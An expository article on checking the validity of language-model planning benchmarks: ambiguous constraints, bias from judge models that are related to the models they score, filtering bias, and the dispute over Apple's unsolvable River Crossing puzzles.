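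They then restricted the problems to a single package with a vehicle already beside it and a destination at most two roads away. The shortest plan has three or four actions regardless of instance size, and almost everything else in the description is irrelevant. Mini now solved more than 75% of the instances, while nano consistently solved fewer than half. Nano apparently had trouble finding even a short plan among irrelevant facts, while mini struggled mainly with longer plans.

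### When a model writes the problems

I2G needs a formal domain, which most everyday planning doesn't have. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) instead uses language models to write scheduling, staffing, delivery and similar problems in ordinary prose. Twenty professional annotators and the researchers first sorted real planning situations into more than 30 task types and collected constraints for each. Basic constraints include time windows and capacity limits. Medium ones add goals such as fairness between workers, and hard ones include recovering from a breakdown or recognising that no plan exists.

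For each problem, the pipeline selects a task type and draws one to three basic constraints, up to two medium ones and at most one hard one. A model called the Generator writes a problem to fit, along with a checklist for marking answers. A second model, the Responder, tries to solve the problem, and a third, the Critic, marks the attempt. If it passes every check, the pipeline keeps the task type and asks for a harder version. It does this by changing the shares $\mathbf p=(p_b,p_m,p_h)$ of basic, medium and hard constraints:

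$$\mathbf p^{\,\text{new}}=\mathrm{Normalize}\big(\mathbf p\odot \exp(\eta[-\alpha,\beta,\gamma])\big).$$

All four Greek letters stand for positive numbers, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, and the exponents are −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the new shares are about 36%, 48% and 16%. If the next problem has four constraints, these shares give 1.4 basic, 1.9 medium and 0.6 hard, which the pipeline would round to one, two and one. This reaches the maximum for medium and hard constraints, so further difficulty has to come from the details of the problem or from the extra rules that some tasks allow, such as rules that depend on earlier actions.

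"Hard" also means hard for the Responder, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters that is much weaker than the best models tested. A failed attempt doesn't show whether a problem was difficult or badly written (for example, contradictory), so the loop needs a separate quality check. Zhao and colleagues had annotators review a batch, and 13.85% of the problems needed corrections to missing or faulty source information, while the rest needed small edits or none. No problems were discarded.

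The finished test set has 467 problems. In May 2026 the leading model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, satisfied 92% of checklist items on average but produced a fully correct plan for 63% of the problems. Zhao and colleagues also used problems from the pipeline to train a model.

These checklists serve the same purpose as a PDDL validator, but they can add rules that the problem doesn't state. In a published example, a factory must make 70 batches over three days, with raw material arriving each morning. The model's plan made only 69, so it was right to fail it. But the error analysis also lists as a mistake that the plan used 177 kg of material on the third day, when 174 kg had arrived. The plan had left 9 kg unused the day before, and the printed problem doesn't state that leftovers are lost. In PDDL, the actions' effects would determine whether material carries over.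 The checklist requires exactly 174 kg on the third day, so even a plan that made all 70 batches on time could fail for using leftover stock.

### When related models write, solve and judge

Zhao and colleagues don't name the models that served as Generator. The Critic was GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which also judged the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, run at three reasoning settings, took the top three places. It may have been the best model, but using an OpenAI model as Critic and judge could also have led to errors that favoured OpenAI's models.

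The judge also makes errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) compared models' verdicts on single checklist items with human labels. GPT-oss-120b scored 88.9% on research reports and 77.1% on records of coding work, where guessing would score 50%. Schedules may be easier or harder to judge, but small error rates add up when a plan must pass every item. If a judge wrongly rejected 3% of satisfied items, each independently, a perfect plan with ten items would fail 26% of the time. The judge's errors could therefore account for some of the gap between 92% and 63%.

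Random errors of this kind would affect all models alike. Errors that models share distort a ranking more, and they are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. Using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially related ones, and understated the accuracy of stronger models.

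A model also gains an advantage by writing the test. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini, GPT and Claude models each write texts for translation into English and then grade all three models' translations. On average, each model ranked itself first. The bias was larger when the same model wrote the texts and graded the translations, but part of it remained when an independent program did the grading.

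In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) traced a similar bias in mathematics and language-understanding tests to its sources. Wrong answer keys accounted for 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes when it takes a test it wrote. Topic choice and writing style accounted for the rest. Yuan and colleagues reduced the bias to almost nothing by combining tests from several models and having the models correct one another's answer keys.

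A good answer key may matter more than an unrelated judge. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six model configurations from two companies answer and grade 24 open-ended exam questions. With the full marking guide, the choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores, and neither family favoured its own answers. On a subset of questions, removing the criteria made almost no difference, but when the official answer was also removed, the judges agreed much less and marked more generously. The study is small and no human graded the answers, but it fits Yuan and colleagues' finding. In PlanningBench, a single model call writes both the problem and the checklist, so if the Generator gets the problem wrong, the mistake enters the answer key unless an annotator notices it.

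A program can check the answers to some everyday problems. In *Automated Benchmark Creation with Agent Interaction*, Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write code to generate calendar-scheduling problems, check whether a suitable meeting time existed, and check whether an answer met each constraint. The developers then reviewed the checking code. A model still judged whether each problem was clear, complete and consistent, and it agreed with human annotators on 86% to 96% of these judgments.

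I2G also used a GPT-5.4 model to write its Transport generator and tested two GPT-5.4 models. An error these models share can't make an invalid plan valid, because the domain's rules determine whether a plan is valid. However, the model that wrote the generator can still influence which instances appear, and those may happen to suit related models.

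## Checking by hand that the constraints are stated correctly

Every instance in a language-model benchmark exists both as text in the prompt and as a formal problem that the marking program uses. Automatic tests such as I2G's cover only the formal version. If the text describes a slightly different problem, these tests still pass, and models lose marks for correctly solving the problem in the prompt.

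### Six things to check

| What must be true | Can a solver check it? | What is left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is reachable | Yes, if it finds a plan or exhausts the search | Instances on which the solver runs out of time |
| No constraint contradicts another | Yes, in the formal version | Conflicts that exist only in the wording |
| Every constraint matters | Yes, by looking for a plan that breaks only that constraint | Deciding whether it matters enough |
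| The wording has one reasonable reading | No | All of it |
| The wording and the formal version agree | Only by comparison with a formal version that someone has already verified | Verifying that version |
| The marking program enforces what the prompt asks | Partly, by running it on sample plans | Choosing the plans and looking for unstated rules |

The first check is worth running even on simple puzzles, since a 2025 test of reasoning models included River Crossing puzzles that have no solution.

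A constraint can pass the third check even when a model could ignore it and still solve the problem correctly. CoPE, the benchmark from *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, has a seven-block problem with the constraint that block 1 must not go on top of block 2. Block 1 starts on block 7 and has to end up on block 6. Placing it on block 2 in the meantime would give a ten-action plan, the minimum, so the constraint does rule out one of the shortest plans. But placing it on the table also gives a ten-action plan, and a solver that never saw the constraint would most likely do that.

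### An ambiguous sentence that passes every automatic check

Consider this scheduling problem:

> Book a briefing and a review, each lasting one hour, in a room that is free from 9:00 to 13:00. Both must start on the hour. The review must be at least two hours after the briefing.

The two hours could run from the start of the briefing or from its end. If $b$ and $r$ are the starting times in hours, the last sentence means either

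$$r \ge b+2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad r \ge b+3 .$$

Without that sentence, there are 12 possible schedules. Three of them satisfy the first formula (9:00 and 11:00, 9:00 and 12:00, 10:00 and 12:00), and only 9:00 and 12:00 satisfies the second.

Suppose the developer chose the second formula. A solver finds a schedule, so the goal is reachable and the constraints don't conflict. The constraint excludes 11 of the 12 schedules, so it affects which answers are accepted. The marking program applies the formula correctly. The first formula would pass the same checks. But with the second, the program will fail a model that books 9:00 and 11:00, which is a reasonable answer.

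A model could satisfy both formulas by choosing 9:00 and 12:00. But if the prompt also required the review to finish as early as possible, the first formula would require 11:00 and the second 12:00, so no answer would be correct under both.

A second person who solves the problem independently will expose the ambiguity only by choosing a schedule that the formula rejects. Asking reviewers about particular schedules is more reliable, for example whether the briefing can start at 9:00 and the review at 11:00. A solver can find schedules that one formula accepts and another rejects, but someone has to think of the second formula first. Once the ambiguity is found, it is easy to fix by writing "The review must start at least two hours after the briefing ends."

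### Constraints written by people

For CoPE (Constrained Planning Environments), three annotators from the research team wrote 100 constraints in words for Blocks World and 100 for CoinCollector, a game about finding a coin in a house. After the constraints were filtered, the annotators manually edited the PDDL to match. To forbid stacking blocks 1 and 2 together, for example, they added a new type of fact for forbidden pairs and a precondition that stops the hand from stacking such a pair. The validator VAL checks each plan against the edited files.

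The constraints fall into four categories. Initial constraints change the starting state, goal constraints change the goal, action constraints restrict which actions may occur or in what order, and state constraints restrict the situations a plan may pass through. Pairing every constraint with every problem would give 10,000 instances per domain, so the team matched each constraint by hand with one representative problem and tested models on those 100 pairs.

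Some of the published examples would not pass all six checks. In one, a red block sits on a blue block, with a yellow block beside them, and the task is to reverse the red and blue blocks. The added goal constraint requires all three blocks to be on the table. In the formal version, this constraint replaces the original goal, so putting the red block on the table solves the problem. But the prompt template prints the constraint after the problem with no indication that it takes priority. A reader who tries to satisfy both goals will conclude that there is no plan.

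An action constraint for the same blocks reads: "If you move the red block you must move the yellow block immediately after." The example solution puts the red block down, then picks up the yellow block and puts it straight back on the table. If moving a block means changing its position, the yellow block never moves, and the shortest plan has eight actions instead of six.

CoPE also deliberately includes some problems that have no solution. In one example, a state constraint forbids stacks of more than one block, but the goal is a stack of two. The prompt asks for "the plan that would solve this problem" and gives no instructions for when none exists.

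The percentages below are valid plans when the model plans directly, without translating the problem into a formal language first.

| Model | Blocks World, original | Blocks World, constrained | CoinCollector, original | CoinCollector, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 | 59 | 93 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91 | 54 | 89 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 92 | 48 | 84 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, non-thinking | 47 | 8 | 76 | 38 |
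| DeepSeek-V3 | 69 | 27 | 80 | 38 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61 | 28 | 96 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3 | 2 | 79 | 36 |

Adding one sentence cuts the average score across the seven rows from 66% to 32% in Blocks World and from 85% to 45% in CoinCollector. The abstract of *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* describes this as consistently halving performance, which is fair as an average but overstates the drop for the best model. Gemini 3 Flash lost about two fifths of its score when planning directly, but only about a quarter, from 97% to 74%, when it first wrote the Blocks World problem in PDDL without the constraint and then edited the file to add it.

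The drop is large enough that much of it is probably real. But a model that understands English perfectly could still fail the examples above, and the scores don't separate such failures from failures to plan. The team also checked 20 samples for the opposite error, a valid plan from formal code that misstated the constraint. They found none and called the rate negligible. This is weak reassurance, because zero out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

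### Constraints added by a program

In *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), a program chooses the constraints. It starts with an ordinary PDDL problem and uses a planner to find a shortest plan. It then proposes constraints that this plan would break, written in a version of PDDL that can describe whole sequences of states. A constraint may require a condition to hold always, at least once, or during at most one stretch of the plan. Or it may require that if one condition holds, another must have held earlier, or must hold at the same time or later.

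The program discards a new constraint if it contradicts or duplicates an earlier one. It checks for this partly by using general facts that the user can supply, such as that a door can't be both locked and unlocked. It then converts the constrained problem into an equivalent one without constraints and solves that with the planner. This confirms that a solution exists and gives the length of the shortest plan, which the marking program needs because the task in the prompt is to find an optimal plan.

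The main example comes from BabyAI, in which an agent moves between rooms through doors. The goal is to reach a red ball, which takes at least four actions. Three constraints raise this minimum to 14: the green door must stay locked, the agent must be in room 1 at some point, and if the agent is ever in room 1, a purple box must be in room 3 at that time or later. The agent starts in room 1, and the starting state counts, so the second constraint is already satisfied and removing it would change nothing.

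The published procedure can let other redundant constraints through. For a condition that must always hold, it selects facts, or negations of facts, that are true at the start and become false somewhere in the original plan. It tests each one separately, even when it joins two of them with "or". In the three-block problem from the first section, "the hand is not holding A" and "the hand is not holding B" each become false at some point. Joined by "or", they form a constraint that no plan can break, because the hand holds only one block at a time. The final planner run doesn't detect this because the problem is still solvable. Comparing the shortest plans with and without each constraint would flag both this case and the BabyAI one.

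LexiCon uses templates to turn each constraint into English. A typical result is "The following expression must hold in every state: 'green_door_1 is locked'." This wording is unnatural but hard to misread. A person can check the templates once per domain, whereas each family of similar sentences in CoPE needs its own review. But because of the template wording, LexiCon does not test whether a model can understand a constraint as people would normally write it.

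Mantenoglou and colleagues generated 150 problems in each of five domains: BabyAI, Blocks World, Logistics, Sokoban and the household simulator AlfWorld. Each domain had 30 problems with one constraint, 30 with three, 30 with five, 30 with seven and 30 with ten. They tested five reasoning models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. In Blocks World, o3 found an optimal plan for 76% of problems with one constraint, 30% with three, 26% with five, 10% with seven and none with ten. With ten constraints, most models failed to find any valid plan, optimal or not, for more than half of the problems. They also tested four models without extended reasoning, and three of these never found an optimal plan for a problem with more than one constraint.

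The program chooses constraints that make plans longer, so a model given ten constraints also has to find a longer plan. The fall in scores could come from the number of constraints, the number of steps or both, and in this respect the results are harder to interpret than CoPE's. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact percentages are mainly of historical interest.

### Solvable problems that misstate the task

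A developer can also have a language model translate ordinary text into a formal version. A planner's success is then poor evidence that the translation is right, because the planner can solve a mistranslated problem too.

Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Planetarium* for Blocks World, Floortile and Gripper, a domain in which a robot carries balls between rooms. Their program turns the model's PDDL and a reference version into graphs of objects and facts. It adds any goal facts implied by the listed ones, since two goals can list different facts but describe the same arrangement. It then checks whether the two graphs are identical apart from object names. Of the problems that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% matched the task. Some of this gap came from a technical mistake in which the models declared types for their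 objects although the Blocks World and Gripper files had none. The models often did this, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored it.

*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and stricter automatic checks. Each translation had to parse, use the domain's vocabulary correctly and yield a plan that VAL accepted. A language model also had to approve it as faithful to the text. Failed translations went back for repair, with up to three attempts in total. The researchers then compared the final versions with reference files, using Planetarium's test where it applied. For problems with durations or numerical quantities, they required the same objects, facts and optimization target, but allowed names to differ. The table gives results for prompts without a worked example.

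| Model | Planetarium problems: accepted | Planetarium problems: equivalent to reference | Problems with time or quantities: accepted | Problems with time or quantities: same structure as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50% | 27% | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93% | 98% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |

The strongest models have nearly closed the gap on simple, templated descriptions. The low figures in the last column overstate the remaining problem, because a faithful translation can differ in structure from the reference. On the Planetarium problems, all of Opus 4.7's translations were equivalent to the reference, but only 77% had the same structure.

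Some of the mismatches are real errors, though. In one example from GPT-4.1 mini, the rover's task in the text is to deliver a soil sample with as few recharges as possible. The translation includes the delivery but not the instruction to minimize recharges. It is valid, solvable PDDL, and the critic approved it.

Rosa and colleagues also compared the critic's verdicts with their own judgment on 24 translations by GPT-4.1 mini, which was also the critic. The two agreed in 13 cases, and a coin toss would have agreed in 12 on average. The critic approved three unfaithful translations and rejected eight faithful ones. In one rejection, it treated a crate being "clear" while resting on another crate as a contradiction, although "clear" means only that nothing is on top. The sample is small and the critic is a weak model by late-2026 standards, but anyone building a benchmark that relies on such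 a critic should at least repeat this audit.

### Rules that the prompt leaves out

Some developers deliberately leave rules out of the prompt, as in TravelPlanner, a widely used trip-planning benchmark from 2024. According to *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), a plan must satisfy all 13 of the benchmark's constraints to pass. Five are "hard" constraints, such as the budget, and eight are "commonsense" constraints, which *ATLAS* (2025) describes as implicit and practical, such as a sensible route. Under one rule, a plan fails if it returns to the same restaurant, even if the traveller never asked for variety.

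*VeriTrip* (2026) defends this kind of test as a way to see whether a model applies common sense without instructions. That is reasonable to measure, but the score then depends partly on whether the model shares the developers' idea of common sense. *ATLAS* gives some reason for caution, because its developers had to change certain unrealistic constraints when they replaced TravelPlanner's stored data with live web searches.

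The marking program can also be too lenient. If a model's action doesn't follow the required format, LexiCon's program substitutes the permitted action with the most similar spelling. For example, the invalid action "restack b c" is two letter changes away from both "stack b c" and "unstack b c", which do opposite things. Mantenoglou and colleagues report that o3 rarely needed such corrections, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed them in 96% of its plans for Sokoban problems with ten constraints. The plans marked for that model therefore often included actions the program had substituted.

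### What developers report about their reviews

To judge these checks, a reader needs to know how many reviewers there were, what they looked for, how often they agreed and how many instances they rejected. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets of all kinds. Of the 298 with human annotators, 52% reported agreement between annotators, 18% reported an error rate and 5% reported any filtering after manual inspection.

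Reporting was far rarer for datasets labelled by a program, which are the closest match to generated planning problems. Only 16 of 293 had human validators. Ten of those gave an error rate, ranging from 1.4% to 16.6% and averaging about 9%. Klie and colleagues consider their figures optimistic because they looked only at leading publication venues.

CoPE's three annotators worked on separate constraints, so there is no agreement to measure. Travel benchmarks tend to document more, perhaps because nobody expects a solver to judge a holiday. Their reviews cover quite different things:

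- For *TREK* (2026), ten doctoral researchers and five travel professionals rated 533 reference plans for realism and whether a traveller could follow them. About 40% of the plans had more than one rater. The average was 4.25 out of 5, and the team revised plans with low or conflicting ratings.
- For *WorldTravel* (2026), each task went through three rounds of verification. In one, a second annotator solved the task independently and compared the result with the reference answer.
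- For *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), the team removed ambiguous requests by hand, and three annotators then judged whether each of the remaining 100 was solvable. The majority agreed with the published label on 97 (95% confidence interval 91% to 99%).
- For *TripScore* (2025), 203 travel specialists with at least two years' experience compared pairs of plans. Two specialists agreed about 72% of the time, and all three who judged a pair agreed 59% of the time.

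*TripCraft* (2025) required its annotators to put a traveller's explicit requirements ahead of general preferences when the two conflicted, and to explain in writing why if no valid plan existed. This rule would have helped in CoPE's block-reversing example.

Of these reviews, the one for *Beyond Itinerary Planning* comes closest to testing the instances themselves, but its 97% covers only the requests left after ambiguous ones were removed. The ratings for *TREK* and *TripScore* concern the quality of plans, and a plan can be realistic and pleasant even when the request is ambiguous. Developers could test the wording more directly by giving two reviewers the same prompt and a few borderline plans, asking which plans are acceptable, and publishing how often the reviewers disagreed with each other and with the marking program.

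## Faulty problems that slip through and the bias that filtering adds

The River Crossing puzzles with no solution come from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a widely discussed Apple study of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The study used four puzzles that a program can enlarge one step at a time, and on each puzzle the models' accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems. Critics replied that the test itself had produced some of the zeros.

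### Apple's four puzzles

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $n$ disks, one at a time, from the first of three pegs to the third, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^n-1$ |
| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers on a line by sliding or jumping forward | $(n+1)^2-1$ |
| River Crossing | Take $n$ actors and their $n$ agents across a river in a small boat | 11 for three pairs |
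| Blocks World | Combine two stacks into one in a given order, with one spare position | Roughly proportional to $n$ |

In River Crossing, an actor may not be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat holds two people in puzzles with two or three actor-agent pairs, and three people in larger puzzles.

Each puzzle had one starting position and goal per size, and every model attempted each of these instances 25 times. A fault in one instance therefore spoiled all 25 attempts at it. A simulator carried out the moves, and an attempt failed if any move was illegal.

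Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Models also began to write shorter chains of thought as puzzles neared the size at which they failed, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving models an algorithm for Tower of Hanoi made little difference.

### Why six pairs cannot cross

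Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat. Apple's simulator had marked every attempt at these puzzles as a failure.

These puzzles are impossible because an actor can't be on a bank with any agents unless their own agent is there too. So whenever both banks have agents, each bank must hold only complete pairs. With six pairs and a three-seat boat, at most three agents can leave the left bank in one trip, which puts three pairs on each side. Someone then has to bring the boat back. If all three agents return, they undo the progress, and the only other legal choice is one complete pair, which leaves four pairs on the left. Sending one pair over and bringing one back gains nothing, and the boat can't hold two pairs. The only other way forward is for all four agents on the left to leave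 together, but they don't fit in the boat. With five pairs, only three agents would be left at this point, and they would fit.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) give the general rule that a puzzle with $N$ pairs and a $k$-seat boat is solvable if $k\ge 4$ or $N\le 2k-1$. They reran the test on solvable puzzles only, with ten attempts at each. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, a result they describe as strong reasoning.

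That seems too generous. With a four-seat boat, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeatedly until everyone is across. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings, but they all follow the same pattern. The model did worst with five pairs and three seats, the largest solvable puzzle for a boat that size.

### The scores at solvable sizes

The River Crossing objection in Lawsen's paper is correct, though the paper is an odd source for a correction. Lawsen says Claude Opus did most of the writing, and The Decoder reports that Lawsen called the paper a joke filled with errors and never meant it as a genuine rebuttal. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cited its mathematical errors in Apple's defence in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*.

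The impossible puzzles in the Apple paper explain less of the models' failure than many readers assumed. The blogger msukhareva, in *On Illusion of Thinking*, calls them the paper's biggest weakness, but notes that accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, which is solvable. The zeros from six pairs upwards are worthless as evidence, but the models Apple tested still did badly when those are excluded. This may reflect those models more than reasoning models in general, since Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two-seat puzzles, which are solvable with at most three pairs.

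Lawsen's other main objection was that models ran out of tokens (words or pieces of words) on Tower of Hanoi. Lawsen assumed ten tokens per move. At that rate, twelve disks need 4,095 moves and about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit that Apple gave Claude and DeepSeek, but thirteen disks exceed it. However, most models' accuracy had collapsed before nine disks, and eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens for the list of moves. Lawsen acknowledged that models failed well below the limit and suggested that they stop early because they misjudge their own limits. The evidence was one model's output, posted on Twitter, which broke off "to avoid making this too long".

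In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues give a good reason to doubt this. The first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and within roughly the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. If a model could produce the full solution and had only cut it short, its opening moves would have been correct. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, it still failed from about eight disks upward.

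Lawsen reported that models did very well on 15 disks when asked for a short program that prints the solution, though there were too few trials for firm statistics. Both msukhareva and Apple's team object that such programs are probably in the training data. A model could indeed recall the program without being able to work through the moves, but the result still makes it hard to argue that the models had no access to a correct method.

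A more convincing explanation is that small mistakes add up. Suppose a solver gets each move right 99% of the time, independently. Its chance of a perfect solution is

$$0.99^{31}\approx 73\%,\qquad 0.99^{127}\approx 28\%,\qquad 0.99^{255}\approx 8\%,\qquad 0.99^{1023}\approx 0.003\%$$

for five, seven, eight and ten disks. The score collapses although the solver is equally reliable on every move. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a test of this idea with ten disks, labelled in random order so that a memorized solution would not help. Models had to give the first $c$ moves, and accuracy fell with $c$ in the way that accumulating random errors would predict. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a remedy. A program asks for one move at a time and accepts an answer only once it leads every other answer by a set number of votes. With this method,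 a language model solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves.

Apple's team doubts that random sampling caused the collapse. They ran DeepSeek-R1 on Tower of Hanoi at temperature zero, which makes it always choose the most likely next token, and it still failed at eight disks. That removes the randomness, but a model can still make mistakes without it. Their better evidence is that models sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, which a constant error rate does not predict. A constant error rate can't explain River Crossing either, because a solver with 99% accuracy per move would solve the three-pair puzzle about 90% of the time. Slips probably explain much of the fall in accuracy on Tower of Hanoi, but the models probably really were bad at River Crossing.

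*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), a later test with nine scalable puzzles, also found sharp drops. Interpreting such a drop requires knowing whether the puzzle can be solved and where the first error occurs.

### What Apple changed

The later version of Apple's paper restricts River Crossing to fewer than six pairs and Tower of Hanoi to at most twelve disks. The stated reason for dropping the larger River Crossing puzzles is that the best boat size becomes four, which "fundamentally changes the problem structure". This is true, but the appendix responds directly to critics without disclosing that those puzzles had no solution and that the first version marked models down for failing to solve them.

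Apple's team also corrected the Blocks World prompt, without listing the change among the replies. Lawsen had noticed that the prompt asked for "the minimum sequence of moves", while the simulator accepted any valid sequence. The revised prompt asks only for "the sequence of moves". In Apple's four-block example, with each stack listed from bottom to top, the start is A, B on the first position and C, D on the second, and the goal is D, B, C, A on the first. A solver can reach the goal in eight moves by first putting B and then A on the spare position. The minimum is seven moves, which requires temporarily placing B on top of D. The simulator would have accepted either plan, but a model following the original prompt had reason to reject the eight-move plan and keep searching for a shorter one. The mismatch could therefore have lowered scores, though nobody has measured by how much.

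According to the revised appendix, Apple's team also filtered the models' answers, keeping only those in the requested format, which included the list of moves. A reply that a puzzle has no solution would presumably be excluded, so it could not count in a model's favour. DeepSeek-R1's revised scores of 18.2% on eight disks and 44.1% on four blocks are also puzzling, because 25 attempts can only give multiples of 4%. Dropping three badly formatted answers would explain the first score, since 4 out of 22 is 18.2%, but the second is impossible with fewer than 34 attempts.

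Apple could have kept the six-pair puzzles and made "no solution" the correct answer. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) recommends a similar approach for medical calculations. Automated auditors flagged 279 of 1,047 answers in one test set as likely errors. When a question has no valid answer, the paper proposes keeping it, changing the official answer to "N/A", and warning models that abstaining is sometimes correct. In a planning test, this would also show whether a model can recognize an impossible goal.

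### Filtering with a planner

Filtering with a planner would have caught Apple's mistake, but it usually removes valid problems too. In *What's the Plan?*, Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor (2024) generated instances in five domains and ran LAMA, a classical planner, on each one. They removed an instance if LAMA found no plan after searching every reachable state or running for ten minutes. When it failed often, they changed the generator's settings until LAMA could solve the problems. They also removed duplicates and instances with empty plans.

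If LAMA exhausts its search without finding a plan, the problem has no solution, but a timeout doesn't prove this. Every legal Blocks World or Ferry instance has a solution, so in those domains a timeout can only remove a valid problem that is hard for LAMA. Changing the generator's settings can exclude many more hard problems, and these never appear in a count of rejected instances. In the harder test sets, Blocks World, Ferry and Grippers had 11 to 25 blocks, cars or balls, while Depots, which combines stacking crates with moving them by truck, had at most 15 crates. Changes to the settings may explain this lower limit, since Depots also had by far the longest plans in these sets, at 132 actions on average.

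Hirsch and colleagues wanted to compare language-model methods on problems that classical planners can already solve, and the filter suits that purpose. They sensibly left classical planners out of the results. If LAMA were added, it would score 100%, because the filter keeps only problems it solved. Suppose LAMA and a language model each solve 80 of 100 problems, and 65 of these are the same. Keeping only LAMA's 80 removes the 15 that only the language model solved, so LAMA scores 100% and the language model 81%, although they did equally well on the full set.

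Testers could avoid most of this bias by keeping the problems that time out as a separate group and, where possible, getting plans for them from a slower planner or from the generator. At the least, they can publish the time limit, the number of timeouts and the settings they abandoned.

### Filtering with a model

Some testers do the opposite and discard problems that a chosen model solves, so that the remaining set is hard. PlanningBench uses a mild form of this by asking for a harder version after each success. The resulting set depends on that model's weaknesses and, to some extent, on chance.

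Suppose two equally good models each solve any given problem 60% of the time, independently. If a tester keeps only the problems that the first model failed, that model's recorded score on them is zero, while the second model gets about 60%. The first model would also get about 60% if it tried them again, so the filter hasn't made the set harder. If the first model's failures instead reflect a lasting weakness, for example with long plans, the problems will stay hard for it, and a model with a different weakness will score higher on this set than on an unfiltered one.

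Filtering out the problems a model solves also raises the share of faulty ones, because the model fails those too. If 20 of 200 candidates are impossible and the model solves 135 of the 180 sound ones, removing those 135 leaves 65 problems, and the impossible share rises from 10% to 31%. A perfect planner could then score only 69%. Testers who filter this way need to check the remaining problems much more carefully than the original candidates.

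### Filtering by taste

Human reviewers may reject sound problems without recording why. A reviewer can confirm a six-block problem at a glance, but one with thirty blocks and an odd goal takes work to confirm and may look like a mistake. Deleting a doubtful problem is the easiest way to deal with it, so the set shifts towards short, tidy problems.

Suppose a benchmark has 180 sound problems, 36 of them hard, and a model solves all except the hard ones, for a score of 80%. If reviewers wrongly reject nine sound problems at random, the model's expected score stays at 80%. If all nine are hard, its score rises to 84% even though the model has not changed.

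Each filter in a series can add its own preference. For *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), which tests planning with software tools, a program first removes items with format errors or tools that don't exist. A language model then judges whether the request is realistic, and a language model also looks for errors in the request, the tools and the solution. Finally, two members of a three-person team independently review each of the 1,109 final instances. This is unusually thorough, and the team tries to correct errors instead of deleting the items. But an unusual request that the language model judged unrealistic might never reach a person. Having people review a random sample of the rejected items would show how often this happens.

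### How many faults remain

Even careful reviewers miss some faulty problems. Suppose a generator produces 200 candidate problems, of which 10% are faulty, and reviewers catch 80% of the faulty ones but wrongly reject 5% of the sound ones.

| | Candidates | Rejected | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 180 | 9 | 171 |
| Faulty | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Total | 200 | 25 | 175 |

If no correct answer can pass on a faulty problem, a perfect planner scores at most 171 out of 175, or 97.7%. Write $f$ for the share of faulty candidates, $c$ for the share of these that reviewers catch, and $d$ for the share of sound problems they wrongly reject. The highest score is then

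$$\frac{(1-f)(1-d)}{(1-f)(1-d)+f(1-c)}.$$

Generating more problems doesn't raise the limit, which is still 97.7% with 2,000 candidates and the same rates. Raising $c$ does, but more sound problems may be rejected too. If two reviewers work independently at these rates and either can reject a problem, on average less than one faulty problem survives, but about 18 sound ones are rejected instead of nine. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because if the wording seems clear to everyone on the team, the second reviewer will probably miss the same ambiguity as the first. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which describes an automated audit of benchmarks for AI agents, identifies the instructions as the place where unstated assumptions most often remain.

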